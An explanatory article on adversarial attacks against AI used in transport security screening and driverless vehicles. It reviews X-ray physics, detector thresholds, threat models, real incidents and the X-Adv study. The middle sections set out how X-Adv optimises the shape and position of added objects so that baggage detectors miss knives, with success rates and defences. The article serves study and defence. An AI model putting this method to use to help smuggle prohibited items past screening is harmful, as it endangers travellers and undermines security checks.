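# Adversarial threats to AI in transportation security screening and autonomous transport

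## How AI screens travellers and drives vehicles

Transport operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to find prohibited items in baggage, compare travellers' faces with their identity documents and drive driverless vehicles. In each system, software turns a sensor measurement, such as an X-ray image or a laser scan of a street, into an alarm, a match or a movement of the vehicle. An adversarial attack is a change to what an AI system senses, or to its training data, that is intended to make the system give a wrong output. Whether an attack works or causes harm depends on the steps between the sensor and the final action.

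### X-ray images of baggage

A baggage scanner sends a beam of X-rays through a bag and measures how much of it comes out on the other side. Every thin slice of material removes a fixed fraction of the photons that reach it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, write this as ΔI/I₀ = −μΔx. Here I₀ is the intensity of the beam that enters the slice, ΔI is the change in intensity and Δx is the thickness of the slice. The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the density and atomic composition of the material. Adding up many thin slices gives the law for an object of thickness x:

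I = I₀·exp(−μx)

If a material has a μ of 0.5 per centimetre, one centimetre of it lets through 61 per cent of the beam, two centimetres 37 per cent and four centimetres 14 per cent. When several objects lie in the beam's path, their values of μx add up in the exponent, so a simple X-ray image shows them as a single combined shadow. Packed bags contain many such overlaps, which makes them hard to search by eye or by software.

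The formula does not include surface colour. Colour depends on which visible wavelengths (390 to 780 nanometres) a surface reflects and absorbs, but X-rays (0.001 to 10 nanometres) pass through the surface. A coat of paint or ink is so thin that its μx is close to zero, so a printed pattern that would mislead an ordinary camera mostly disappears. The image therefore records material and thickness, and variations in thickness across the image show the object's shape.

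However, one measurement cannot separate the effect of material from that of thickness. A single centimetre of a material with a μ of 2 also lets 14 per cent through, and would appear in the same shade of grey as the four centimetres above. Dual-energy scanners therefore measure the bag at two X-ray energies. At each energy, ln(I₀/I) equals μx. The thickness x is the same at both, so dividing one result by the other cancels it and leaves the ratio of the two attenuation coefficients, which differs between kinds of material. Software then colours the picture by material, commonly orange for organic matter and blue for metal. These colours are unrelated to the objects' visible colours, so a red toy and a green toy of the same plastic look alike. Where objects overlap, the ratio reflects a blend of their materials.

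Computed tomography (CT) helps separate overlapping objects. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles around the bag, and a computer calculates the attenuation in each small cell of the volume. Objects that overlap when viewed from above may appear well apart from the side, and the operator can rotate the three-dimensional image to see them from different angles.

### From an image to an alarm

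The software that searches the image is an object detector, usually a neural network. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a width and height, a label such as "knife" and a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1. Developers train the detector on images in which people have marked the correct boxes. They adjust its parameters to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, one for wrong labels and one for wrong locations. A trained detector often puts several boxes around one object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that largely overlap it.

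A threshold determines which scores raise an alarm. If the threshold is 0.5, a box that scores 0.6 raises an alarm and one that scores 0.4 does not. A human operator then looks at the image and either clears the bag or sends it for a hand search. The score can be read as a probability only if the detector has been calibrated so that, for example, nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct.

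Two figures describe how well a screening system performs. The detection rate is the share of real threats that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose that 10 bags with a prohibited item and 1,000 harmless bags pass through one scanner. With invented but plausible numbers, the same detector might give these results at three settings:

| Threshold | Threats flagged (of 10) | Detection rate | Harmless bags flagged (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
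|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 100% | 300 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 70% | 20 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold catches more threats but leads to more searches, and raising it does the opposite, while the detector itself gets no better. At the middle setting, operators examine 109 bags to find nine prohibited items, even though the false alarm rate is only 10 per cent, because harmless bags are so much more common. Prohibited items can be even rarer in real traffic. In SIXray, a public collection of more than a million X-ray images from subway stations, fewer than 1 per cent contain one.

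Measured rates also depend on what the testers put in the bags. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained several detectors of the 2010s on dual-energy images. On ordinary test bags, one of the best flagged 99.87 per cent of the prohibited items and 0.00 per cent of the harmless ones. On 200 images of real weapons and 200 of harmless metal objects with a similar outline, its detection rate fell to 81 per cent and its false alarm rate rose to 11.5 per cent.

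The look-alikes explain the false alarms, but not why the detector missed more of the real weapons. Those images came from a different make of scanner, which may be part of the reason, although the same type of detector had performed well after a change of scanner in another of the team's tests. The study's abstract highlights a false alarm rate "as low as 5%", which means little without the detection rate. In these now-dated results, the detector with that false alarm rate found only 40.5 per cent of the weapons, while the one with the highest detection rate, 85.5 per cent, raised false alarms on about 21 per cent of the harmless objects.

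### Body scanners and face matching

Most airport body scanners use millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave that passes through clothing and reflects from skin and hidden objects. Software searches the reflections for anything unusual and marks the spot on a generic outline of a person, so no image of the traveller's body is displayed. An officer then checks that spot by hand. Detection and false alarm rates for body scanners are calculated over people instead of bags.

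Face matching compares two photographs by using a neural network to convert each face into a long list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The system scores how similar the two lists are and accepts the match if the score exceeds a threshold. A document check compares the live face only with the passport photograph, while a boarding gate may compare it with a gallery of everyone booked on the flight. An impostor needs to raise the score because a high score lets the traveller through, whereas in baggage screening a high score flags the bag, so a smuggler needs to lower it.

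### How a vehicle responds to a stop sign

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the standard design into perception, planning and control. Perception builds a description of the surroundings from sensor data, planning works out where the vehicle should go, and control moves the steering, accelerator and brakes. To obey a stop sign, for example, the system must detect the sign, plan a stop and apply the brakes.

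The car has up to three main kinds of sensor for the job:

- A camera records a flat, detailed colour image. It is cheap, but it works poorly in low light and does not measure distance directly.
- Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and times their return. An echo from 60 metres away arrives after about 0.4 microseconds. Many such echoes form a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions that gives accurate distances and outlines.
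- Radar sends out radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has moved on, and the gap between the two reveals the distance. The Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by motion, reveals the relative speed. Radar copes well with fog and rain but gives a much coarser picture than the other two.

Lidar can locate a stop sign as a flat plate on a post, and radar may return an echo from the metal, but the system detects the red colour and lettering mainly through the camera. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor, can protect against the failure of one of them, but it helps less when identifying an object depends on only one.

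The camera image goes to a detector of the same general kind as the one in the baggage scanner, and the detector again outputs a box, a label ("stop sign") and a score. A tracker then links the boxes from one video frame to the next. At 20 frames a second, the car moves about 0.7 metres between frames. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres to stop. If the detector first finds the sign at 60 metres, the car has 28 metres, or two seconds (40 frames), before it must start braking. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they confirm an object, and they keep a confirmed object for a while if the detector misses it in a few frames. One missed frame therefore has almost no effect, but if the detector misses the sign in nearly all of the 40 frames, the car may not start braking in time.

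The planner needs the car's own position. The car estimates this by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors, often to within centimetres, and may compare the result with a detailed stored map. If the map includes the stop sign, the car has a record of the sign that does not depend on the camera. The planner also predicts how nearby road users will move. It then computes a path and a speed that falls to zero at the stop line, and the control software turns this into brake commands.

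Khan and colleagues point out that each stage relies on the output of the one before. The brakes cannot detect a sign independently, so an error in perception can affect how the car moves, although the tracker, the map or another sensor may compensate for it.

### End-to-end and vision-language models

The modular design leaves intermediate results that engineers can inspect. If the car runs the stop sign, they can check whether the detector missed it, the tracker dropped it or the planner failed to respond to it. An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this chain with one neural network, which takes in sensor data and outputs a path or control commands. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving. The network may learn to slow down at stop signs without producing a box labelled "stop sign".

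When a driving system is trained as a single network, developers don't have to decide in advance which facts about a scene one module should pass to the next, so useful details are less likely to get lost. However, faults are harder to trace, and if there is no separate sign detector to test, researchers have to measure how an attack affects the car's path. In practice, the distinction between single-network and modular designs isn't sharp, because a system trained as one network can still report the objects it detects.

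Some developers of vehicles and drones also use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Given a camera image and a question about what the vehicle should do next, the model can guide the planner or select an action directly. Its broad training helps it handle scenes that developers did not anticipate, such as a handwritten detour notice. However, attackers can exploit its ability to process written words, which a plain sign detector lacks.

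### Where these systems are in use

By 2023, deep-learning detectors were already helping inspectors search X-ray images at airports and other transport hubs, according to Liu and colleagues. Researchers have collected large sets of images from scanners in airports and subway stations. Regulators require screening equipment to be certified, so airports cannot install software just because it scores well in a paper.

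Driverless taxis have grown quickly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provided 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 US cities by late October 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its fleet had 4,000 vehicles that month, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. Since 14 October, anyone with the company's app has been able to hail a driverless ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

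Waymo's cars do not currently carry passengers on freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The company then paused freeway rides in every market, though it still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). These were ordinary driving failures, which show that a driverless car can misread a road scene even when no one is attacking it.

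People still help operate driverless cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator data to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September. Over the third quarter, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides.

The Chinese company Baidu runs a comparable service, Apollo Go. According to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), it had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in California alone over the same months. The count of 30 cities covers everything from road tests to fully driverless service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Apollo Go carries passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai, and it is testing on public roads in London and on Hong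 Kong's airport island. In Wuhan, long its showcase city, it stopped taking paying passengers after a number of its cars stalled at the end of March. Some districts have since reopened, and in November the company was running road tests in one part of the city to prepare for a phased return.

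## What counts as an adversarial attack

In 2013 two research teams independently discovered an effective way to alter an image slightly so that a model mislabels it while people still recognise what it shows, according to a guide by the US standards agency NIST (2025). Researchers usually write the condition for such an attack as

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x is the original image, y is the correct answer, δ is the change to the pixels and ε is the largest change allowed. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, can be measured as the largest change to any one pixel, the number of altered pixels or a total over the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8 under the first measure, the attacker may make each pixel up to eight levels lighter or darker. Liu and colleagues use the same condition for object detectors, where y stands for the correct boxes and labels.

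To find δ, the attacker searches within the limit for the change that most increases the model's error, the same quantity that developers reduce during training. Tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up across many pixels. For example, a simplified detector might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and add up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, shifting every pixel by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.3. A score of 0.6 would fall to 0.3, below an alarm threshold of 0.5. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can calculate how the error responds to each pixel and use those values much like the weights.

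### Why the limit suits pixels better than objects

The limit ε is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that it is a poor proxy even for digital images. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a large change. If the picture is a pattern of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest change possible.

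In the physical world, the attacker cannot directly control pixels. A pattern on a road sign covers a few pixels when the car is far away and many more when it is close, and its appearance varies with the angle, light and weather. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) therefore lists as a requirement that attacks on vehicles have a stable effect under varied conditions. The same pattern produces a different δ in every video frame, so there is no single change to compare with ε.

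For baggage, Liu and colleagues replace the pixel limit with a search over real objects. The attacker adds an object to the bag and chooses its shape P and position C so as to minimise

M[ f( R(x₁, …, xₘ, x_adv) ), correct answer ]

The terms x₁ to xₘ are the bag's other contents, x_adv is the added object, R is the scanner that turns them all into an image, and M measures how well the detector f performs on that image. The limits on the attacker are practical, such as what they can make and fit in a bag, so the formula has no ε.

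Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example. Most attackers have to preserve something other than the input's appearance to a close observer. A smuggler's bag must still contain the prohibited item, and a disguise must look enough like a real face that a guard does not react, but someone who defaces a road sign may not have to preserve anything.

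The broader definition fits these cases better, because it covers any change intended to make the system give a wrong output. The change can be large and obvious, and the attacker doesn't need to have calculated it. An attack is physical if the attacker makes the change in the world in front of the sensor.

### Goal, knowledge and access

"The detector can be fooled" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach.

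An attacker may try to make a system miss an object that is there (a hiding attack) or report one that is not (an appearing attack). Any error is enough for some attackers, but others need a particular wrong answer. Many experiments count it as a success when the detector labels a knife as scissors, but this does not help a smuggler if scissors also raise an alarm. NIST distinguishes between attacks that make a model give wrong answers, attacks that stop other people using the service, and attacks that extract private information. Vehicles are exposed to the first two kinds, since a robotaxi that will not move is useless to its passenger and may block the street.

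Adversarial attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. Few outsiders know that much about the model in a working checkpoint or robotaxi, but researchers run white-box tests to find out how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's inner workings. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the type of network but not its parameters.

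Access determines what the attacker can do with that knowledge. A traveller controls the contents of one bag, and a pedestrian controls their own clothes and perhaps an object by the road. Someone with access to the training data could plant errors in it before the model is used. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the model's answers can improve a change by trial and error, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts. Making that many attempts is easy against an online service. At a checkpoint, each attempt would mean sending another bag through the scanner in front of staff, and the attacker might never see the detector's score.

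A transfer attack avoids those attempts. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, designs a white-box attack against it and uses the result on the real target. This can work because models trained for the same task often learn similar boundaries between labels. Success also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Liu and colleagues tested both white-box and transfer attacks. In the transfer tests, they assumed that the attacker knew what the target detector was for but nothing about the model itself.

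Timing also affects who has the advantage. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, if attackers settle on a method first, developers can collect examples and train the model to recognise them. If the model is fixed first, it has to withstand whatever attackers think of later.

### Related problems that are not adversarial attacks

| Problem | Example | Why it is different | Who mainly deals with it |
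|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concealment | A bag covers a stop sign | The sensor receives no evidence of the object | Road authorities, or screening staff at a checkpoint |
| Accidental error | A detector misses a clearly visible knife | Nobody caused the error on purpose | The software's developer |
| Unusual conditions | Snow covers a sign | The cause is the weather | The developer, and the operator who decides when to drive |
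| Computer intrusion | Someone breaks into a server and turns off alarms | The attack bypasses the sensor and the model | Computer security staff |
| Vandalism | Someone smashes a camera | The aim is damage, not a wrong answer | The operator and the police |

NIST does not count plain inaccuracy or attacks on the computers that run a model as attacks on machine learning. Liu and colleagues draw a similar line when they set aside an earlier attack on a full-body X-ray scanner because it was not aimed at a neural network. Attacks on computers and attacks on machine learning can overlap, however. An intruder who gets into a server may use the access to alter training data, which NIST does count.

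Concealment is the hardest category to separate from adversarial attacks, because it also involves a deliberate change in front of the sensor. However, concealment keeps evidence out of the sensor data, while an adversarial attack makes the software misinterpret the data it receives.

### Hard cases

Laying a dense item over a prohibited one is more useful in practice to treat as concealment than as an adversarial attack. If the upper item absorbs nearly all the X-rays, the image contains no usable trace of the one below, so a detector that reports no prohibited item has read the image correctly. Liu and colleagues say that putting an object on top of the prohibited item "violates the definition of adversarial examples", and they kept their own added objects clear of it. Gilmer and colleagues prefer to count any input that someone designed to cause a mistake, which would arguably include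 this case. But retraining the detector cannot recover evidence that the scanner never recorded. The screening authority has to deal with the problem through scanners that view the bag from other angles and rules for opening bags that are too dark to read.

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel published a video of its members disabling driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on them. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group opposed a planned expansion of both services, saying that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. Whether this was an adversarial attack depends on why the cars stopped. It was one if the software mistook the cone for an obstacle in the road, because the protesters had then deliberately caused a wrong output. If the software correctly registered something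 on the car and waited for help, they had only obstructed it. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that neither company answered questions about the cause. It also quoted Ziwen Wan, whose research found that ordinary objects can make driving software too cautious, but that research used open-source data, not Waymo or Cruise cars. The cause matters because a developer could correct a misreading, but a car that stops for good reason would still need someone to remove the cone.

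Jason Carr, a video maker in Arizona, filmed Waymo cars stopping when he stood near the road in a shirt with a stop sign on it. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), records no actual harm. According to CarExpert, some viewers objected that the cars had just stopped for a pedestrian, so Carr tried again from the footpath. Carscoops reports that Carr guessed the cars took him for a construction worker holding a sign. That is plausible, since Waymo told FOX 10 Phoenix that it prepares its software to respond to workers with stop signs.

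If the software treated the print as a real instruction, Carr's demonstration was an appearing attack. If someone wore the same shirt with no intention of fooling a Waymo car, the error would be accidental. That difference might matter to the police, but the developer has to handle both cases. Gilmer and colleagues had already made this point in 2018, when they listed pedestrians in road-sign shirts among the ordinary situations that a driverless car must cope with.

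In a 2025 video, a car drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The definition with a pixel limit excludes this case, because a whole painted wall is far from a small change to an existing image. The broader definition includes it, because someone built the scene to make a driving system report a clear road. It still counts even though the picture might also deceive a person. Camouflage and disguises deceive people too, and Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarial inputs are not specific to neural networks. The vehicle's developer is responsible for the weakness and can add a sensor that measures distance directly. Testing only against small pixel changes would not reveal the problem.

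In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen had a Toyota covered in a computer-generated pattern and driven past a roadside camera made by Flock, whose products read number plates and identify vehicles. The camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as one, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. This is a clear example of a hiding attack, even though nearby drivers could see the garish pattern. The camera's maker must guard against such attacks, because the image still showed a car and only the software failed.

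The evidence for the wrap is limited to one public test, which by Swearingen's account followed about 31 million trials. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but that a pattern that defeats one often fails against several others. He is still looking for a pattern that works on many models at once, the same problem that anyone planning a transfer attack faces. Other opponents of the cameras use simpler methods. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Minnesota who holds a sign on a long pole in front of a camera. He also wants to prevent identification, but he does it by concealment, which better recognition software would not overcome.

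### Incidents outside research

The best-documented attempts to deceive AI systems for gain come from outside transport. NIST reports that the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020 by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They used masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. The figure counts only attempts the company noticed, so it does not show how often such attempts succeed. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get false driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

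NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical searches common in the research literature. None of NIST's examples of real-world evasion involves a baggage checkpoint or a driverless vehicle.

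Most reported incidents with robotaxis involve obstruction or damage. Safe Street Rebel carried out dozens of cone protests over a few months, according to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), though Cruise said they had little effect on its fleet. In Los Angeles, people smashed and burned Waymo cars during protests in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In San Francisco in January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three people inside, and the car would not drive off while he stood so close (SFist, 2026). KQED covered another incident, in which two men stood in front of a Waymo to demand a passenger's phone number. In the last two cases, the car correctly detected the people, and they took advantage of the fact that it stops for anyone close by.

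The same applies to a series of incidents in Denver. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police there believe one man has stopped Waymo cars and thrown eggs at them about 30 times since the service opened in September 2026. He blocks them with his own car and with traffic cones, which Waymo's software treats as marking no-entry areas. Prosecutors said they did not believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage, although officials are still investigating. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, puts the cost to Waymo at about $2,000.

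Few cases of deception are on record, partly because simpler methods work. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and is more reliable than a subtle pattern, which may not transfer to the real system. A successful attack can also leave little trace. If a detector misses an item and the operator clears the bag, no alarm prompts anyone to investigate. Known cases therefore come largely from failed attempts and from people such as Carr and Swearingen who publicise their own. Even when the result is public, outsiders often cannot tell whether the software was deceived or was too cautious, because only the company has the records of what the software detected.

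## Objects that hide prohibited items from X-ray detectors

Printed patterns are nearly invisible under X-rays, so an attacker who wants to mislead a baggage detector has to rely on the material, thickness and outline of objects. Liu and colleagues did this in X-Adv, which they presented at a security conference in August 2023 and described as the first physical attack on neural networks that search baggage images. The look-alike objects of Gaus and colleagues came earlier, but they were not designed around a particular model or meant to hide anything.

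### How X-Adv works

X-Adv searches for the shape and position of an added object that most damage a detector's output. To improve the shape step by step, the attacker has to know how each small change would alter the X-ray image. This is hard to know for a real scanner because manufacturers keep secret how their machines turn a measured beam into a coloured image, and the process varies between machines.

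Liu and colleagues therefore simulated the scanner. They scanned samples of known thickness and fitted a curve for each material:

g(d) = a·exp(−b·d) + q

Here d is the thickness of the material, g is the colour value of a pixel, and a, b and q are constants. The exponential comes from the law of attenuation. To add a simulated object to an existing X-ray image, they multiplied the two images pixel by pixel. This follows from the same law, because the fractions of the beam that pass through each object multiply. If the bag's contents let through 40 per cent at some point and the new object lets through 50 per cent, together they let through 20 per cent.

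The simulation is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a slight change in the object's shape alters the image. It can then trace the effect all the way to the detector's error:

∂(error)/∂(shape) = ∂(error)/∂(image) × ∂(image)/∂(thickness) × ∂(thickness)/∂(shape)

The first factor comes from a detector that the attacker fully controls, the second from the fitted curve and the third from geometry. The computer repeatedly adjusted the shape to raise the error, with a penalty for jagged distortions that would be hard to manufacture. No such calculation was available for the position, so a second network proposed positions, received a reward when the error rose and learned to propose better ones. The whole search took about a minute for ten images on one graphics card.

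Liu and colleagues ruled out covering the prohibited item with the added object, partly because of the definition of an adversarial attack and partly because a traveller can't control how a bag will lie in the scanner. An overlap arranged at home may be gone by the time of the scan. However, their software kept the added object out of only part of the box drawn around each item, so partial overlap may account for some of the measured effect.

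### Results on stored images

The main measure in these experiments is mean average precision (mAP), here on a scale from 0 to 100. Average precision summarises the trade-off between the detection rate and precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are correct) over all alarm thresholds for one kind of item, and mAP is the mean over all kinds. A box counts as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps the true box closely enough.

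A fall in mAP is therefore not the same as a rise in missed weapons, since wrong labels and false boxes also lower it.

Liu and colleagues attacked four detectors. SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose designs, while DOAM and LIM are versions of SSD adapted to X-ray images. The test images came from two public collections. OPIXray has 8,885 images of five kinds of blade, and HiXray has 45,364 images from airport scanners, covering items such as batteries, liquids and laptops.

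In the white-box tests, the average mAP of the four detectors fell from 71 to 22 on OPIXray and from 65 to 36 on HiXray. Adding unoptimised objects reduced the OPIXray average only to 62, so extra clutter explains a small part of the drop. The effect also varied between items. DOAM's score for multi-tool knives fell from 81 to 9, but its score for laptops barely changed, probably because a laptop fills so much of the image that a small object nearby makes little difference.

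Transfer attacks, in which objects designed on one detector were tested on another, were weaker but still substantial. The average on OPIXray was 39. Results ranged from 27 to 55, and the three weakest came from objects designed on Faster R-CNN and used against the SSD family. All four detectors used the same underlying image-processing network, VGG-16, and in each test the source and target were trained on the same dataset. A manufacturer's detector could differ from an attacker's substitute far more than these four differed from one another.

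Most of the experiments rewarded any wrong label, but a smuggler needs the detector to miss the item altogether. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues changed the objective so that the detector would treat everything as background. DOAM then missed 1,632 items in the 1,776 OPIXray test images, compared with 1,274 under the original attack. Both counts use a strict confidence threshold of 0.8, at which a detector also misses some items in ordinary bags. However, mAP was higher under the hiding attack (39 versus 23) because the original attack produced more false boxes with high confidence. Those boxes would draw attention to the bag at a checkpoint, so the original attack is less useful to a smuggler even though it lowers mAP more. A screening authority that judged the danger by mAP alone would wrongly rank the original attack as the greater threat.

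### The test with a commercial scanner

For the physical test, the team made objects from designs optimised on DOAM and packed them in bags with prohibited items and borrowed belongings. They passed the bags through a type of scanner common at railway stations and airports, and collected 80 images of bags containing the objects. They then ran three detectors, trained on other images from the same type of scanner, on these 80 images.

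| Detector | mAP without attack | Best position found | Object slightly shifted or turned | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4 | 33.2 | 51.0 | 76.2 |
| LIM | 96.2 | 29.5 | 51.4 | 77.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 24.7 | 57.4 | 75.6 |

The attack worked almost as well with real objects as it had in simulation, where detector scores for the same 80 images were between 27 and 30. But much of the effect depended on the objects' position, which can change when luggage moves. When the objects shifted slightly, the detectors regained between 18 and 33 points, and when the objects were placed at random, the detectors recovered most of their accuracy. The objects also had some effect on items the team had not designed them for, with DOAM scoring 46 in that test.

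Liu and colleagues used the scanner of a commercial inspection system to produce their images, but they had no access to the manufacturer's detection software, which is a trade secret. They used a Faster R-CNN model as a stand-in. The experiment therefore does not show how the software at a working checkpoint would have responded, and it does not fully support their statements that they attacked a commercial inspection system and that such systems can be "easily deceived".

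The team then released XAD, a dataset that lets others test detectors without a scanner. Of its 5,587 images, 4,537 are ordinary ones for training. For the rest, the team packed 210 arrangements of items and scanned each five times, once without the attack and four times at increasing severity, which gives 840 adversarial images. Since the other contents stay the same within each set of five, a change in the result can be attributed to the attack. DOAM's mAP fell from 92 without the attack to 73, 50, 31 and 28 at the four levels. XAD covers only scissors and three kinds of knife, and all its images come from one model of scanner, so a good score on it is little evidence of how a detector would perform on firearms or with other machines.

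### Three countermeasures

The least demanding defence Liu and colleagues tried was data augmentation. They pasted simple patches into training images at random, so that the detector learned to find blades next to odd objects. On OPIXray, this raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23 to 47 and left its score on ordinary bags at 74. With real objects and a real scanner, the score under attack rose from 33 to 51.

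Liu and colleagues' second defence was a separate classifier that flags attacked images instead of looking for the prohibited item. They trained it on a different attack and tested it on X-Adv, where it was right only 57 to 77 per cent of the time. They concluded in their conference slides that such classifiers "cannot reach high accuracy".

Another of their figures suggests that this verdict is too harsh. The area under the curve, which measures how well the classifier ranks images, was between 96.5 and 98.9 per cent. If one picks an attacked image and an ordinary one at random, the classifier gives the attacked image the higher score at least 96 times in 100. A classifier that ranks images this well but mislabels so many probably has its threshold in the wrong place. A screening authority could move the threshold, but would need examples of the new attack to know where to put it.

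Adversarial training, in which developers include attacked images in the training data, worked best, but its benefit depended heavily on which attack they included. When Liu and colleagues trained an SSD detector on standard pixel attacks, its score for folding knives still fell from 77 to 20 under X-Adv. With training on X-Adv itself, the score fell from 78 to 56. The detector trained on X-Adv had an overall mAP of 53 under attack, compared with 19 for an ordinary SSD, and performed no worse on ordinary bags.

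In the physical test, the adversarially trained detector scored 59 under attack and 91 without it. The average doesn't show the serious gap between the scores for scissors (89) and utility knives (18). The training and test objects were different, but the same method produced both. The result therefore shows that a developer can prepare for a known attack, but not how well the detector would perform against a new one.

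Before publication, the team disclosed the results and countermeasures to two companies that provide X-ray inspection services and to a user of X-ray equipment at an airport checkpoint. They advised the companies to adopt adversarial training and to run X-Adv against their own detectors, which would give them white-box results that outsiders cannot obtain. They also urged the airport to keep human inspectors, and said that a smuggler would still find it hard to get past them. This expectation is reasonable, since an inspector may recognise a knife that the software has missed, but the team did not test it with real inspectors.

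### Newer detectors

The detectors attacked in X-Adv were weaker than later designs. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues tested six later detectors on OPIXray and found mAP scores from 85 to 92, compared with 65 to 74 for X-Adv's targets before any attack. The difference was largest for straight knives, where the best new detector scored 84 and none of X-Adv's targets scored above 41. A knife that a detector barely finds in an ordinary bag is presumably easier to hide, so X-Adv may overstate the danger to current software. But the physical test weakens this argument, because the detectors in that test started above 90 and still fell below 35.

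Newer research mostly measures accuracy on ordinary bags, which does not show whether a detector can withstand objects designed to fool it. *CSPCL* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025) helps detectors based on transformers, a newer type of network, separate overlapping objects better. *STING-BEE* (2025) instead applies a vision-language model to baggage scans, and *OneFocus* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 52,124 X-ray images with written descriptions to help such a model handle new kinds of contraband. These models may rely on different image features from the 2023 detectors, so objects designed to fool those detectors could be less effective against them, but nobody appears to have published a test.

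In *CRaFT-XDet* (November 2026), Hossain, Mahin and colleagues still listed adversarial changes among the unsolved weaknesses of X-ray detectors, citing X-Adv as evidence. They include artificial disturbances in training and try to make the detector ignore a bag's background. Ignoring the background is relevant because an added object that does not cover the knife can affect detection only by changing the knife's surroundings. But their headline figures, an mAP of 94 and a detection rate of 93.9 per cent, are for ordinary images from the SIXray collection. The measurements from 2023 remain the main published evidence on robust training against physical objects.

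### Would a second view or a CT scan help?

X-Adv optimises its objects for a single view from above. *Delving into End-to-End Dual-View Prohibited Item Detection for Security Inspection System*, by Jia, Ma and Chen, reports that checkpoint machines with two views now outnumber those with one. From the side, the added object has a different outline and a different position relative to the prohibited item, so a design that works from above may fail.

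How much a second view helps depends on how the software combines the views. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if either view shows a threat, which is how *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019) scores a scanner with two nearly perpendicular views. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a knife in 70 per cent of images from each view. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the knife in both views 49 per cent of the time. This rule also causes more false alarms. If the detector flagged 10 per cent of harmless bags in each view, again independently, it would flag 19 per cent overall. The misses may well be correlated, though, and an attacker who knows about the second view can search for an object that works against both.

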